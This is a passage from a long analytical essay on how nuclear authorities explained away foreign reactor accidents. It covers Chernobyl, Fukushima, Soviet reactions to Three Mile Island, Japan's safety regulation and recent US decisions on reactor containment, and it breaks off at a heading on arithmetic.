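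The Chernobyl reactor's design was somewhat less unusual than the nuclear industry has claimed. The American government's N-Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, now closed, also combined graphite with water cooling, although the European Nuclear Society has written that no other type of reactor does. The N-Reactor's version was safer because losing its water reduced its power.

Canada's CANDU reactors, which it has also exported, do have a positive void coefficient. Heavy water, a form of water that absorbs very few neutrons, flows through tubes to cool the fuel, and a large separate tank of it slows the neutrons. If the tubes lose their water, the tank keeps slowing neutrons and the power rises, but less and more slowly than in an RBMK. CANDUs also have two independent shutdown systems, one that drops rods into the tank in about two seconds and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid.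 Only the Soviet design combined a large positive void coefficient with a shutdown that took 18 seconds and could start by raising the power.

Like the RBMK, Britain's gas-cooled reactors had no full containment building. Their designers relied on the vessel around the core, which in later models is made of concrete several meters thick, and on the carbon dioxide coolant, which, unlike water, cannot suddenly boil. That is a reasonable defense of the design, but British officials could not honestly call the lack of a containment building a distinctively Soviet flaw.

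It is also uncertain whether an American-style containment would have held at Chernobyl. IAEA analysts told the Los Angeles Times in 1986 that one would have greatly reduced the release. Steinberg's commission thought nobody had done enough research to know. Containment had worked at Three Mile Island, but the pressure there built up far more gently.

Steinberg's commission made perhaps the best case for calling the accident Soviet. It found that the reactor violated the Soviet Union's own safety rules, including the one requiring a shutdown system that reliably stops the chain reaction. The designers had listed none of the violations, and until 1984 the nuclear safety inspectors belonged to the same ministry as the designers. The commission wrote that such a reactor "could only be operated in a country where there was an inadequate safety culture." It used "safety culture", a term INSAG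 had introduced in its first report on the accident, to mean the habit of putting safety ahead of output, from the control room up to the ministry.

But other countries had weak safety cultures too. Ahearne, who led the NRC after Three Mile Island, thought the causes of that accident and Chernobyl were "actually not very different". At both plants he saw complacency, poor procedures and staff who did not understand their reactor. Three Mile Island, too, followed an ignored warning. In 1977 the same kind of valve that later failed there stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but the manufacturer did not pass a clear warning to other plants, though one of its engineers had urged it to. In 2002 Davis-Besse came close to another serious accident, which Lyman blames partly on lax oversight by the NRC.

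American failures of this kind were smaller and harder to hide. A presidential commission published the story of the 1977 warning within months of Three Mile Island. The RBMK's designers refused to give Steinberg the instrument records from Chernobyl, and he had to read copies, contaminated with radioactive dust, at the Soviet Supreme Court. The Soviet Union was more secretive, which explains why the flaws lasted so long. But organizations elsewhere also explain away their own near misses, so this lesson of the accident applied to every country with reactors.

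### The safeguards since then

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Chernobyl Accident and Its Consequences*, a fact sheet from the American industry's main lobby group, still says that such an accident "could not occur in the United States", citing reactor design, regulation and emergency planning. People disagree about whether the country is now giving up some of these safeguards, and the dispute grew sharper around the accident's fortieth anniversary in April 2026.

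On the accident's thirtieth anniversary, an NRC spokesman cited thick, steel-lined containment buildings as a difference from Chernobyl. The NRC later decided not to insist on them. The first large test of that decision is Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming from TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded. X-energy wants to build four gas-cooled reactors without containment buildings beside a chemical plant in Texas. The NRC has also relaxed its emergency rules, and since 2023 has let developers of small reactors and new reactor types propose planning zones of much less than 10 miles.

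Lyman thinks the main motive is cost, since containment is among the most expensive parts of a plant. He points out that Natrium's power could also surge out of control, and that X-energy's own analysis shows its fuel could overheat by several hundred degrees. He also sees a Soviet precedent. In 1986 the NRC criticized Soviet analysts for leaving serious accidents out of their safety case, presumably because the analysts thought them too unlikely. A rule the NRC issued in March 2026 lets developers choose which accidents to analyze, using a method for which Lyman says the agency has set no standard.

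The NRC still requires a developer without a containment building to show that all the barriers together, including the fuel itself, would keep radioactive material in. The physical argument for doing without the building is that light-water reactors need strong ones because their water is under great pressure and would burst out as steam, whereas the sodium in a Natrium reactor is close to atmospheric pressure and hundreds of degrees below its boiling point. Supporters of the design also cite an experiment at EBR-II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. On 3 April 1986, three weeks before Chernobyl, engineers there turned off the cooling pumps at full power and kept the control rods from moving. The fuel and the structure around it expanded in the heat, and the chain reaction died away by itself.

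That experiment is good evidence that a sodium reactor can be much more forgiving than an RBMK. But EBR-II had less than a tenth of Natrium's power, and boiling sodium tends to add more reactivity in a larger core. A containment building is most useful against an accident that nobody analyzed, and analysts are most likely to have missed one in a new design. Lyman's "Cowboy Chernobyl" label for Natrium goes too far, since the reactor has no graphite to burn and faster shutdown rods. Outsiders can also challenge American permits, as a local environmental group is doing in Texas with his organization's help. Lyman has a stronger case on containment buildings, which American officials cited for 30 years as a reason why Chernobyl could not happen in their country. They cannot use that reason for a reactor that has none. TerraPower still needs a separate license to operate the plant, which will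 require evidence about Natrium itself.

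## How did Fukushima become a Japanese failure?

After Chernobyl, Western officials distinguished its RBMK reactors from their own. An Indian nuclear commission's website was still making this distinction in 2010, when Downer found it likening the risk of living beside an "intelligently-designed (i.e., not RBMK)" plant to that of driving 125 feet. But the reactors that melted at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 were light-water reactors of American design, each with a containment, and Japan was a rich democracy. Anyone who wanted to say that such an accident could not happen at home therefore had to find another difference.

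### What happened at the plant

For the Carnegie Endowment report *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, Acton and Hibbs (2012) reconstructed the accident and interviewed Japanese officials and executives about its causes. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest on record in Japan, struck at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March. Three of the plant's six reactors were running, and they shut down automatically. The earthquake destroyed all six power lines into the plant, but the emergency diesel generators started.

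The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later. The plant's license was based on a wave of at most 3.1 meters. In 2002 the owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had raised its own estimate to 5.7 meters, but Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), neither reviewed the new figure nor added it to the license. The seawater pumps that removed the reactors' heat stood 4 meters above sea level, and the main buildings stood at 10 meters. In computer reconstructions, the wave was 13.1 meters high just before it reached land. In a few places the water climbed to more than 17 meters.

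Eleven of the 12 generators failed, largely because the tsunami had wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled them. Five reactors lost all alternating current, which is known as a station blackout. The backup batteries of units 1 and 2 were under water. Unit 3's batteries, designed for eight hours, lasted about 30. Even with electricity, the operators could not have removed the heat, because the seawater pumps were wrecked.

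Every instrument in the control room of units 1 and 2 went dead, and workers took batteries out of their own cars to power a few of them. The fuel in unit 1 began to melt within three or four hours of the earthquake, in unit 3 after nearly two days, and in unit 2 after about three days. The hot fuel gave off hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings of units 1 and 3 and probably unit 4. That June the Japanese government estimated that the plant had released about 15 percent as much radioactivity into the air as Chernobyl.

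### Bad luck and an old plant

Some early foreign accounts blamed nobody. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, said that the nuclear plants hit by the tsunami had all "acted as they were meant to, including Fukushima". The American Nuclear Society thought the outcome could be considered a "success", given that the designers had not considered a natural disaster on that scale. Both are interpretive defenses. King had a point about the neighboring plant, Fukushima Daini, which was hit by a 9-meter wave and did not melt down. But the reactors at Daiichi did melt down, which they were not designed to do.

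King also called the tsunami "an extremely unlikely event". Japanese researchers had found layers of sediment showing that huge tsunamis flooded the region about once in a thousand years, most recently in 869. At that rate, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 percent chance of being hit by one.

The bad-luck explanation becomes a relevance defense when someone adds that Japan is unusually prone to such bad luck. This is true of tsunamis but, as Downer points out, less true of natural hazards in general. In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant slightly harder than its design basis allowed. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported on internal emails showing that American regulators knew many reactors might face stronger earthquakes than their designers had expected. Acton and Hibbs add cases since 1999 from France, India and Japan itself. They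 note that operators shut the running reactors down safely in every one of those cases, so a plant's safety margins are usually enough. An American or French official could reasonably say that a 13-meter wave was unlikely at home, but not that natural hazards would stay within a plant's licensed limits.

Others blamed the plant's age. George Monbiot, a British environmental columnist who defended nuclear power after the accident, called Daiichi "a crappy old plant with inadequate safety features". Downer's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* also quotes him comparing critics who cited Daiichi against modern reactors to people who would cite the Hindenburg airship against modern air travel. Monbiot's evidence was that Fukushima Daini, a newer plant, had survived. But the wave there was about 4 meters lower and the plant stood 2 meters higher, so its survival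 is weak evidence that newer reactors are better.

British officials used the same argument in private. Soon after the accident, a civil servant wrote in an email that the business department needed to present the dramatic-looking events in Japan as "part of the safety processes of this 1960's reactor". The Guardian published that email and others in June 2011. According to Downer, they showed the government working closely with three nuclear companies, Areva, EDF Energy and Westinghouse, to play down the accident and protect plans for new British reactors. The civil servant was arguing both that the reactor was working as intended and that it was old. He or she chose this explanation before anyone could know how the accident would end, and in the same period that British officials were advising their citizens to leave Tokyo.

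The age argument is partly true. It suited a government that wanted to build new plants, but it suits a country that runs old ones much less. In February 2011, a few weeks before the tsunami, NISA had allowed the oldest reactor at Daiichi to run for ten more years. Its review focused on worn equipment and did not reconsider the risk from tsunamis. Acton and Hibbs found the same narrow focus on aging parts in other advanced nuclear countries.

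Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association defended nuclear power without blaming Japan. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Fukushima-what have we learned so far?* (2011), he conceded that nuclear accidents "do in fact happen", which many people in the industry had always tried to deny, and that reactors everywhere need reliable cooling after shutdown. He called the evacuations disastrous, but he thought the accident confirmed that nuclear power was "essentially safe" because he hoped that radiation would kill nobody. His argument is not one of the four defenses, since it accepts that accidents will happen elsewhere and claims only that people can live with them.

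### Blaming Japan

Newspapers soon turned to the people who ran and regulated the plant. The New York Times ran a long article headlined "Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant". NISA, the nuclear regulator, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as Soviet inspectors had belonged to the reactor designers' ministry until 1984. Senior regulators retired into well-paid jobs at the utilities, a practice known as *amakudari*, "descent from heaven". TEPCO's top managers had resigned in 2002 after the company admitted that its staff had hidden problems from regulators and falsified reports for over a decade.

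Downer does not dispute such facts. He objects to the conclusion readers were likely to draw from them, a version of the compliance defense in which the accident was "Japanese" rather than "nuclear" and operators and regulators at home followed the rules.

Foreign experts also compared hardware, making claims that could be checked plant by plant. At a February 2012 panel described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons from Fukushima and Implications for China* (2012), James Acton said that Japan protected its emergency generators much less well than Europe did. A Chinese panelist added that upgrades to existing plants and much greater redundancy in new ones made a similar disaster in China highly unlikely.

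The most quotable statement that the accident was Japanese came from Japan's own parliamentary investigation. In July 2012 NAIIC, an independent commission appointed by the parliament, the Diet, called the accident "a profoundly man-made disaster" that the people responsible could and should have foreseen. In an English preface to the report, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that the disaster was "Made in Japan" and that its fundamental causes lay in "the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture": reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, devotion to "sticking with the program", groupism and insularity. He added that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had held the same posts.

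*Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, from the industry news service World Nuclear News, said the commission had singled out no organization as responsible, "but rather Japanese culture itself". This was a fair summary of the preface. NEI Nuclear Notes (2012), a blog run by the American industry's lobby group, called Kurokawa's account of the bureaucracy's mindset "very uncomfortable". Foreigners could now quote an official Japanese document to make the relevance defense, as a British minister had quoted "even the Russians" in 1986.

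Japanese readers got a different preface. *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?* (Ikeda, 2012) translates the matching passage, which does not contain the phrase "Made in Japan". The passage traces the accident to the decades of rapid economic growth, when politicians, officials and businessmen pursued the same national goals and created a system of "regulatory capture", the economists' term for when a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

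In *Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima*, posted to an academic mailing list, the American journalist Richard Katz (2012) argued that foreigners were getting a fatalistic story about culture while Japanese readers got a list of specific errors that people could have corrected. He cited a newspaper summary of the report, according to which TEPCO had estimated that sea barriers and other reinforcements would cost 80 billion yen (about $1 billion) and then took only limited steps. The contrast was real but less complete than Katz suggested, because the Japanese preface, in Ikeda's translation, also mentions lifetime employment, promotion by seniority and a national mindset that took such things for granted.

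Nobody has fully explained why the versions differ. Okumura (2012), replying to Katz, pointed out that the English summary appeared on the same day as the Japanese report, too soon for an ordinary translation, and that the prefaces were not the only difference. Kurokawa replied to critics that the two summaries were similar in length but different in content, and that some foreign media had praised the report. That explains why there are two texts, but not why only the English one contains the cultural explanation. He may have thought foreigners needed it, since the English preface says the report could not fully convey the mindset behind the negligence, especially to a global audience.

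In *Stop blaming Fukushima on Japan’s culture*, Gerald Curtis (2012), a political scientist at Columbia University who specializes in Japan, made the best-known objection to the cultural explanation. He called it "the ultimate cop-out", because if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility. Individual choices had mattered. The plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, disobeyed orders not to cool the reactors with seawater, which would ruin them, while TEPCO's management still hoped to use them again. Curtis also observed that if Japanese people were reflexively obedient, the commission could hardly have written such a scathing report. He thought that putting an organization's interests ahead of the public's was just as typical of the American banks behind the 2008 financial crisis.

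Watanabe (2012) made a similar point, quoting the historian Naoko Shimazu, who had written in the Guardian that obedience, insularity and the rest exist in every society. Ikeda pointed out that if the peculiarity of the Japanese was the cause, people would assume every other country's plants were safe. He also thought the commission exaggerated the danger of radiation, so he was not a neutral critic. He ended by calling its report unscientific and saying that it was what was really "Made in Japan", though he had just rejected that kind of explanation.

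Kurokawa's claim that other Japanese people might have done no better can be tested, because other Japanese companies had plants on the same coast. The Tohoku Electric Power Company owned the Onagawa plant, about 75 miles north of Daiichi. Before construction, one of the company's civil engineers, who knew the local history of tsunamis, insisted on a higher site farther from the sea. The tsunami devastated the town of Onagawa, but the plant escaped serious damage. At Tokai-2, about 100 miles south of Daiichi, another company had partly finished a wall and waterproofing around its seawater pumps. This work saved the cooling for two of the plant's three emergency generators.

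The three companies shared a culture and a regulator, but only TEPCO's reactors melted. The comparison is rough because the waves were higher in some places than in others. Still, a trait shared by the whole country cannot explain why one company moved its plant uphill and another did not. Culture may have made warnings easier to ignore, however. People with long experience of the Japanese program told Acton and Hibbs that Japanese society had little tolerance for challenging authority.

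### How far Japan fell short

Acton and Hibbs make the strongest case for a local cause, and it depends very little on national character. They compare what TEPCO and NISA did with what the IAEA recommended and what plants in other countries had installed.

The original tsunami estimate of 3.1 meters was the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached on the Fukushima coast in 1960. The IAEA recommended looking back into prehistory to protect plants from events that might happen once in ten thousand years. One catalog lists 12 tsunamis in and around Japan since 1498 that exceeded 10 meters, including six that exceeded 20 meters.

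TEPCO's calculations were also poor. A tsunami climbs as it runs up a slope, so engineers must model the ground and buildings in its path. The IAEA's inspectors found that TEPCO had apparently left out the detailed layout of the plant. TEPCO told them a 5.7-meter wave would not climb significantly higher. But in 2008 its own staff had simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake, and the preliminary results reportedly showed a 9-meter wave climbing to more than 15 meters. TEPCO said it doubted the results and meant to study them further. It gave them to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

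NISA gave little attention to the risk of a tsunami. A senior official confirmed that the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed any simulation of how high a tsunami would climb at the plant. Japan's main design guide for reactors, last updated in 1990, did not mention tsunamis by name, although the IAEA had asked for computer modeling of them in 1983.

A plant can also survive a flood that nobody predicted if its backup equipment is high up or watertight. Most German reactors had at least four emergency diesel generators, plus extra ones designed for outside events such as floods. The closest comparison is Chinshan in Taiwan, which had essentially the same reactors as units 2 and 3 at Daiichi. It stood 12 meters above sea level, with two gas-turbine generators at 22 meters and reservoirs of cooling water at 62 meters. A wave like the one at Fukushima would probably have flooded the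 main site, but it should not have reached the spare generators or the water. TEPCO could have done something similar with ordinary engineering, and Japanese utilities announced many such changes within weeks of the accident.

Acton and Hibbs concluded that the accident was preventable and that it revealed no "previously unknown fatal flaw" in nuclear power. They were careful about hindsight, writing only that better methods "might" have predicted the tsunami. They also thought it unfair to put much of the blame on the operators, who were working in the dark, in high radiation and with few instruments.

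The weak point is the standard of "international best practice", which Acton and Hibbs assembled from the best features of plants in several countries. Many plants outside Japan lacked some of those features. American rules required a plant to survive a station blackout for only four to eight hours, and some senior European experts thought that the Fukushima reactors had probably met that standard. One expert said that many American plants had no stronger on-site power supply than Daiichi, though another thought that equipment the United States had required after the September 11 attacks might have saved the Japanese reactors. No working French reactor had a backup way to remove its heat if it lost its normal water source. Acton and Hibbs report all this themselves. They show that Japan was worse on tsunamis and had weaker backup power than several European countries, but they don't show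 that every other country was well prepared.

### What other countries had in common with Japan

Downer accepts that TEPCO and its regulators made serious mistakes. His objection is to treating their mistakes as exceptional.

He starts with the reactors' American design. In the United States, 23 units had the same General Electric containment, the Mark I. American authorities had approved the design several times, as had those in Switzerland, Spain and India, among others. The design does little to explain how the accident began, because the wave would have disabled any reactor whose pumps and power supply stood where TEPCO had put them. It does more to explain how bad the accident became. Steam built up inside the containments until they leaked, and American officials had worried about the small size of this type since the 1970s. A country with the same containment could not dismiss that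 part of the accident, even if its own plants stood high above the sea.

Japanese regulators had also reassessed the reactors over the years, using newer methods, and kept declaring them safe, most recently only weeks before the accident. This weakens the argument that Daiichi was merely a relic of the 1960s. Regulators in every country with aging reactors issue similar opinions.

Downer's best evidence concerns what happens after a meltdown begins. Daiichi's workers had to improvise, borrowing flashlights from nearby homes to read the gauges. A former safety manager said that the emergency plans had never mentioned using seawater to cool the core. The NRC had developed guidelines for such accidents in the United States, but it did not require operators to train in them or show that they knew them. When it audited American plants in 2011, it found that they had largely neglected the guidelines.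 The Japanese and American systems shared a weakness that had made the accident worse and had nothing to do with the tsunami.

In its own review after the accident, the NRC found another shared weakness. It concluded that its assessments "do not adequately weigh the risk" of threats to emergency generators. It ordered some changes, but in February 2012 it licensed two new reactors in Georgia without requiring their owners to adopt any rules that resulted from its Fukushima work. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against.

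Downer also argues that even if a particular accident could have been prevented, it does not follow that all accidents can be. Somebody could have prevented any particular burglary, he argues in effect, but nobody concludes that a country can abolish crime. The French experience supports Downer as well as Acton and Hibbs. After a storm flooded the Blayais plant in 1999, French regulators made all 19 of the country's nuclear stations check their flood defenses, and the owner spent 110 million euros on improvements over seven years. French plants were better protected against flooding as a result, so Acton and Hibbs are right that the difference from Japan was real. Yet after Fukushima the same regulators prepared about a hundred new rules, expected to cost some 10 billion euros. This supports Downer, because the regulators had evidently not known how much protection the plants still lacked.

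Japan's reputation before 2011 is a harder problem for anyone who blames the accident on Japanese failings. The Washington Post asked in a headline who could build a completely safe reactor if "the competent and technologically brilliant Japanese" could not. Downer notes that nuclear authorities had promised for decades that Japanese reactors were safe. Some foreigners knew of problems, including the NRC, which blamed "inadequate regulatory oversight" for a fatal accident at a Japanese fuel plant in 1999, but in a report that Acton and Hibbs describe as internal. Foreign experts had therefore either missed how weak Japanese regulation was or failed to warn the public plainly. After Fukushima, many of the same institutions vouched for reactors in their own countries, where they had stronger reasons to be lenient.

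## Had the Soviet Union and Japan dismissed accidents abroad before their own?

The Soviet press blamed capitalism for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, seven years before Western officials called Chernobyl a Soviet accident. Soviet newspapers faulted profit-seeking private firms and saw no danger in nuclear power itself, according to *The Soviet Nuclear Power Industry* (1981), a study by the US Office of Technology Assessment. The Soviet Union officially had no private firms, and its newspapers assumed that planners using scientific methods would look after the public.

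This argument treated accidents abroad as irrelevant because of differences in economic systems rather than reactor types. But Soviet planners had output targets, which can crowd out safety much as profits can.

### What Soviet officials said after 1979

Grigoriy Medvedev, a nuclear engineer who had once worked at Chernobyl, was a department head in the Soviet nuclear power administration in 1979. In *Chernobyl Notebook*, Medvedev (1989) recalls that the details of the American accident appeared only in an information sheet for internal use. He says senior officials got the bad news, while people lower down got fragments that did not contradict the official view that nuclear plants were completely safe. He wrote after Chernobyl and was angry with the officials he describes, so he is not a neutral witness. But the IAEA also concluded in 1992 that Soviet plants had not been learning from operating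 experience.

In public, Soviet officials were extremely confident. In 1980 the academician M. A. Styrikovich told readers of the magazine Ogonek that nuclear plants were "stars in the daytime" and perfectly safe. In February 1986 Ukraine's power minister, Vitalii Skliarov, put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" in *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat* (Rylskii 1986), an article in an English-language magazine that the Soviet embassy published in Washington. He offered the figure as reassurance, but if he meant each reactor, it was twice the core-melt rate in the American study of 1975. In the same article, Chernobyl's chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, whom a Soviet court later convicted over the accident, said that automatic systems would shut down the reactor within seconds "even if the incredible should happen".

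None of these men mentioned Three Mile Island in the passages these accounts preserve. Their statements are good evidence of complacency but weaker evidence that anyone had studied the accident and rejected its lessons.

The best-known Soviet statement of the period has the same limitation. *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* (1983), an article by B. A. Semenov in the IAEA's bulletin, does not name Three Mile Island and refers only to the "well-known difficulties and problems" of many other countries. It says that one advantage of the RBMK was its more than 1,000 separate primary circuits, the loops that carry water past the fuel, so that "a serious loss-of-coolant accident is practically impossible." Semenov was then head of the IAEA's department of nuclear energy and safety, though a note said the views were his own.

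His claim had a technical basis. In a light-water reactor, all the fuel sits in one vessel, and a large leak can uncover the whole core. A stuck valve had partly uncovered the core in Pennsylvania. In an RBMK, a burst tube uncovers only the fuel inside it. But the tubes were not fully independent. A labeled drawing in Semenov's own article shows that they shared pumps, distribution pipes and steam drums, so a break in one of those could affect many tubes at once.

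He also wrote that construction and operation had "fully confirmed" the advantages on his list. Ten RBMKs, the type used at Chernobyl, were running by the end of 1982. Together they had operated for roughly 40 reactor-years, far too little to confirm that any accident is practically impossible.

Strictly speaking, Chernobyl did not prove Semenov wrong. He was addressing loss-of-coolant accidents like the one at Three Mile Island. The RBMK's worst weakness was that its chain reaction could run away, and this is what burst the cooling tubes at Chernobyl.

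### What Soviet insiders knew

Other people in the Soviet system were worried. On 20 May 1983, the same year as Semenov's article, a KGB officer in Moscow reported that the RBMK's design made it practically impossible to add a protective shell. This made the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants "the most dangerous with regards to their future use", Samoylov (1983) wrote in a passage that somebody underlined.

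Anatoly Aleksandrov, the director of the Kurchatov Institute, seems to have worried too. By Medvedev's account, about a year before Chernobyl he told Communist Party members at the power ministry that God was still sparing them "a Pennsylvania". His remark implies that he did not believe such accidents happened only under capitalism.

There was also some open dissent. In autumn 1979 Kommunist, the party's theoretical journal, published an article by Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, and the economist Yuri Koryakin. They argued that the planned expansion would use too much land and cooling water in the crowded European part of the country, and that moving spent fuel long distances was risky. They wanted to group future plants in remote regions. Publishing this was bold, but they criticized where the reactors would go and did not warn readers about the RBMK's control rods or its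 behavior when water turned to steam. The government kept planning nuclear heating plants for cities, and by 1983 two were under construction, in Gorky and Voronezh.

In *The Soviet Syndrome* (1979), Motyl and Karatnycky described documents circulating among dissidents elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, partly about two mishaps at a Czechoslovak plant. The dissidents who wrote them did not oppose nuclear power as such. They made the more modest request that the authorities tell people living near nuclear plants how the plants worked and how safe they were.

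The most useful warning came from inside the Soviet Union, though it never properly reached Chernobyl's staff. In November 1975, operators at the Leningrad plant were bringing an RBMK reactor back to power after an unplanned shutdown. Xenon had built up in the core, and the operators had pulled out many control rods to overcome it, as Chernobyl's operators would do in 1986. Power surged in one part of the core and a fuel tube burst.

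If the Soviet Union had taken Three Mile Island seriously, it might have learned to share reports of near misses between plants, though probably not that its control rods were dangerous, since American reactors had nothing like them. Sharing reports was one of the main American lessons, because a warning from Ohio had failed to reach Pennsylvania. By the end of 1979 the American industry had set up an institute to share such reports and inspect plants. A Soviet equivalent could have told Chernobyl's operators about the Leningrad accident and the control-rod effect that physicists found in 1983, though the designers might not have allowed it.

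Fred Bernthal of the NRC visited the Soviet Union in early 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and found Soviet experts starting new studies of accident probabilities and centralizing responsibility for safety. "They are going through much the same thing", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety* (1987), comparing this to the American experience after Three Mile Island.

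### Japan after Chernobyl

Japan studied Chernobyl more carefully than the Soviet Union had studied Three Mile Island, and left a clearer record of what its officials decided. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body that wrote the guidelines for licensing reactors, set up a special committee within weeks. In its final report, in May 1987, the committee found no urgent need to change Japan's safety rules or emergency plans. The American NRC reached almost the same conclusion in its draft that September, for similar reasons. The Japanese committee also listed matters to keep in mind, and in the summer of 1987 the commission started a panel on severe accidents, those that go beyond the design basis and badly damage the core.

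In May 1992 the commission, drawing on the panel's work, judged such accidents so unlikely at Japanese plants that they were practically inconceivable from an engineering point of view. It still strongly encouraged the power companies to prepare for them, but left the preparations voluntary.

The companies did prepare, over about ten years. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO added vents to relieve pressure in the containments and connections that let neighboring reactors share electricity. The companies planned mainly for accidents that begin inside a plant, for example with a failed pump. The connections were of little use when a tsunami knocked out power at neighboring reactors at the same time. A binding rule would have helped only if it had covered earthquakes and floods, and the commission might have written one that didn't.

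TEPCO had told people that a severe accident could not happen, which made it awkward to prepare for one openly. In October 2012 an internal reform group acknowledged that the company had not done more because it feared that new severe-accident measures would alarm local people, strengthen opponents in court and lead to demands that it close its plants until the work was finished.

The Japanese call this belief in absolute safety the "safety myth". The Nuclear Safety Commission had discussed the myth in its white paper for 2000, the year after a fatal accident at a fuel plant. It said that most nuclear specialists did not believe nuclear power was absolutely safe, and that the idea had spread partly because of a wish to win public acceptance.

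Emergency planning suffered in the same way. In 2006 the commission began aligning its guidelines with IAEA recommendations on evacuation, but NISA, the nuclear regulator, asked it to stop because the change might cause public anxiety. Japanese plans then covered people within 8 to 10 kilometers of a plant, but in 2011 the government evacuated everyone within 20 kilometers. Downer notes that radiation meters at the plant could not display readings as high as a catastrophe would produce. Officials also failed to use a computer system that forecast where the radioactivity would go, and some families spent days in places that someone in the government knew were contaminated.

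### The decision on long power cuts

Japan's clearest refusal concerned station blackouts like the one at Daiichi. The United States adopted a rule in 1988 requiring plants to show they could survive one for several hours. Japan's 1990 design guide said designers need not consider a long blackout, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the backup generators. In practice, officials counted any blackout over about 30 minutes as long.

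A working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which knew of the American rule, reviewed this in the early 1990s. In 1993 it left the guide unchanged, arguing that Japan's power grid failed less often than America's and that Japanese generators were more reliable. Papers that the commission released in 2012 show that its staff had asked the power companies to write the justification for leaving out long blackouts.

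The comparison with America was largely true for ordinary failures. But it relied on separate records for power lines and generators, which are of little use for judging the risk of an event that destroys both, as the earthquake and tsunami did at Daiichi. The plant then had no outside power for more than a week.

Haruki Madarame, the commission's chairman at the time of the accident, told the parliamentary investigation, NAIIC, in February 2012 that Japan had spent its time making excuses for why it didn't have to work on the problem while other countries were doing so.

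It is less clear that copying the American rule would have saved the reactors, which may already have met its standard. The rule alone would not have led TEPCO to put generators on higher ground, but a serious study of long blackouts might have led the company to train its staff for them or consider what could cause them.

### Three later warnings

On 27 December 1999 a storm drove water over the dike at Blayais, a French nuclear plant on the Gironde estuary. The water ran through underground passages into the lower levels of two reactor buildings and disabled some of the emergency cooling pumps. The backup generators kept working, and nobody was hurt.

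The lesson for Japan was that one flood can disable several safety systems at once. The French then added watertight doors and sealed passages, and the same measures might have kept some of Daiichi's electrical equipment dry. But a storm in an estuary does not look much like a tsunami, and failing to copy another country's repairs is different from considering and rejecting them. In hindsight, Blayais is a much more obvious warning than the 1993 decision.

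The next flood came on 26 December 2004, when the Indian Ocean tsunami entered the seawater intake of the Madras plant in southern India and flooded the pump house. Operators shut down the one reactor that was running, and the main buildings stayed dry.

Japanese officials did not dismiss this event. In 2006 NISA and the power companies studied the effects of a wave higher than the one assumed for Japanese plants. According to NAIIC, NISA and TEPCO knew from that year that a tsunami reaching ground level at Daiichi could cut off all electricity, and that losing the seawater pumps could damage the core. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the danger, but gave it no specific instructions. NISA and TEPCO had accepted that the foreign event was relevant and then failed to act for five years, which none of the four defenses describes. Protecting the pumps alone would probably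 not have been enough against a 13-meter wave, but moving some generators and electrical panels uphill could have been.

The third warning came from American preparations for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large areas to an explosion or fire. The plants needed portable equipment and ways to cool the fuel without the normal controls. American officials briefed NISA on these measures, but NISA did not tell the Japanese power companies about them. NAIIC concluded that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had put them in place.

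Unit 1 melted down so soon that crews would have had little time to bring pumps through the debris. Units 2 and 3 melted down much later, so trained crews with portable pumps and batteries would have had a much better chance there. NISA had a partial excuse, because the United States treated the details as security secrets. TEPCO had less reason than NISA to see the warning, because it had never received the briefing.

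### Why two cases do not give a rate

The Soviet Union and Japan are included here only because they had accidents, so they can't show whether countries that dismiss accidents abroad are likely to have their own. American, British and French officials also dismissed Chernobyl, and none of their countries' power reactors has melted down since. In 1979 Tony Benn, Britain's energy secretary, congratulated himself on having helped to keep the Three Mile Island type of reactor out of the country, and Britain had no comparable accident afterwards.

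If nearly every country dismisses nuclear accidents abroad, the habit cannot explain why the Fukushima accident happened in Japan and not in Spain. Suppose that about 30 countries have reactors, that all of them dismiss every accident abroad, and that disasters then strike two of them at random. Both will have a record of dismissing warnings, even though the dismissals made no difference. The real situation may be close to this. Downer points out that people came to see the 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each as an exception, and that Fukushima seemed to be going the same way.

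Calculating a rate would require comparing countries that acted on foreign warnings with countries that did not, and there have been too few meltdowns for that. The evidence is also lopsided. NAIIC had legal powers to demand documents, and it searched for missed warnings after the accident had shown which ones mattered. Nobody has searched as hard through the files of a regulator that avoided an accident by luck, or counted the foreign warnings that Japan ignored without harm.

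The specific measures each country turned down are better evidence. For the Soviet Union, the link from Three Mile Island to Chernobyl depends on a reporting system that it might have built and then might have censored. Japan's link is much more direct, because its nuclear regulator, NISA, had heard about equipment designed to cool a reactor after the loss of normal power and controls, and five years before the tsunami it had heard how a wave could cause that loss.

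## How far should a foreign accident be discounted, and why is it discounted further?

An official who hears of a meltdown abroad has to decide how much to raise the estimate of the risk at home. The official could count it like a domestic accident, ignore it, or give it some weight in between. A one-line formula covers all three options, and working through it shows a mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice.

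### The arithmetic

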